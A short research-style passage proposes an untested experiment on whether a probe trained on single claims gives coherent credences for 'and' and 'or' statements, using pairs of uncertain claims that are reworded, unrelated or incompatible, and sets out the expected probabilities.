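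No published study appears to have trained a probe only on single claims, fixed its scale, and checked its scores for "and" and "or" statements against the bounds set by probability theory. Such a test would need claims the model is unsure about. A researcher could use three kinds of pairs in which both claims have credences near 0.5: the second claim could reword the first, be unrelated to it, or be incompatible with it. Coherent credences for these pairs, in that order, would be near 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for "and", and near 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for "or". A probe that only added the log-odds of the parts would give about 0.5 in all six cases.
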